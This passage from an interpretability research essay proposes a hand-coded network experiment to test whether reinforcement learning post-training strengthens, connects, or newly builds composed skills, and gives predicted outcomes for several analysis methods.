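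*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combinations can also improve the separate skills. Ordinary training may therefore strengthen f and g while also connecting them, which makes its results hard to classify.

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) partially examines the inside of such models by comparing their internal representations of text after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. It also found that two small Qwen models developed some ability to combine remembered knowledge with information in the prompt while training on each skill separately. A researcher should therefore measure any existing route from f to g before training the combination.

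*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* followed every written step of a small transformer that learned to simplify strings of symbols. Reinforcement learning first strengthened the basic steps, and the model then began to replace chains of steps with a single one. The written steps can't show whether the model built a new unit for each shortcut or performed the old steps in sequence without writing them down.

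### Planting four known changes

A decisive experiment would plant f and g in a network, change the network in four known ways and run every test on each version. A hand-coded network with six layers, 2,000 neurons per layer and 1,000 circuits would be a suitable base. Its circuits would have to share neurons but should still work, and it would have fewer weights in total than the matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The researcher would first need to check that noise stays low when one circuit feeds another.

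For simplicity, f sends g a single on/off signal, and g has the same kind of switch as the rotation circuits. For signals between 0.25 and 0.75, the switch opens in proportion to the signal. The base needs several pairs of circuits to serve as f and g because the four versions have different starting points.

| Version | Connection from f to g in the base | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 0.5, planted deliberately, which turns g half on | The connection rises to 1 |
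| Connected | 0 | The connection rises to 1 |
| New unit | 0 | A new four-neuron circuit reads f's input and produces g's output |
| Interference turned useful | 0.17, because f and g share one of six copies | All input to g becomes five times stronger |

In the last version, g's switch originally blocks the leak from f. Multiplying the leak by 5 raises it to 0.83, which turns g fully on. The ordinary input to g also rises from 1 to 5, but this makes no difference because an input of 1 already opened the switch fully. Other circuits that share a neuron with g could now turn it on too, so the test inputs should leave those circuits inactive.

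The researcher would first make these changes by hand, so that there is no doubt about what changed, and then try to reproduce them by training. To get the connected version, the researcher could freeze f and g and train only the weights between them. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a theoretical model of this kind, in which the neurons that perform single steps are frozen and attention learns to give them the right inputs. To get a new unit, the researcher could delete f's output throughout training. Deleting it again afterwards would check the result, since only the new unit should keep working. All four versions should reach the same accuracy, and an unchanged copy of the base should serve as a control.

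### Predicted verdicts

The table gives predictions, not results. Each column assumes that the view behind the test is right and that the test works as intended.

| Version | Circuit comparison | Weight decomposition | Steering recovery | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Reused: same edges, larger effect | Reused: one component rescaled | 100% | 26 bits |
| Connected | Old parts, one new edge | Old directions joined | 0% | 36 bits |
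| New unit | New: extra parts, f not needed | New: a component the base lacked | 0% | At most 276 bits |
| Interference turned useful | Old parts, one new edge | Reused: g's input rescaled | At most 33% | 26 bits |

The steering test adds a fixed amount to g's input in the base network. In the stronger version, adding 0.25 raises the signal from 0.5 to 0.75 when f is active, so g turns fully on. When f is inactive, g receives only 0.25 and stays off. In the interference version, adding 0.25 raises the signal from 0.17 to 0.42 when f is active, so g turns one-third on. No other fixed amount makes g depend more on f. In the other two versions, f's signal never reaches g in the base network, so steering can't distinguish a connection from a new unit.

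The description lengths assume that a program refers to each of the 1,000 circuits by a 10-bit number and stores each strength in 16 bits. Strengthening an existing input takes one circuit number and one strength, or 26 bits. Connecting two circuits takes two numbers and one strength, or 36 bits. A new unit with 16 weights takes 276 bits, but if its weights match those of an existing circuit, the program can copy them and needs only three circuit numbers, or 30 bits, which is less than the connection takes.

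The weight decomposition may have trouble with the new unit, which reads what f reads and writes what g writes. Only its directions in the layers in between are new. If the old components already span those layers, the method must detect that reproducing the unit would take many old directions.

### Disagreements that would count against the distinction

The right answer is clear for the stronger version and the new unit, so a test that misclassifies either is wrong. The two methods should give different results for the interference version. Circuit comparison should classify it with the connected version, because f now affects g and did not before. Weight decomposition should classify it with the stronger version, because training only rescaled an input. If both predictions hold, "new or rerouted?" has no single answer for this version, even though the researcher knows every weight. It would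 still be possible to say definitely which connections have an effect and which components changed.

The sceptic's full claim needs stronger evidence. A single test would have to give different results for the same pair of networks when the researcher changes only the random seed, the cut-off or the number of components, even though every setting classifies the clear cases correctly. Repeating the experiment with more circuits in the same number of neurons would show whether these reversals become more common as superposition increases. They should be rare in a weight-sparse transformer.

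A graded series would test whether there is a natural boundary between making a connection and strengthening one. The researcher could plant connections of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 0.5 in the base, then raise each to 1. Starting from 0 gives the connected version, and starting from 0.5 gives the stronger version. If every test's result changed near 0.25, where f's signal first gets through g's switch, the network would have such a boundary. If the boundary moved with the cut-off, or differed from test to test, the distinction would be a matter of degree. Repeating the series with a version of g that responds to every signal, however weak, would show whether the boundary depends on the switch.
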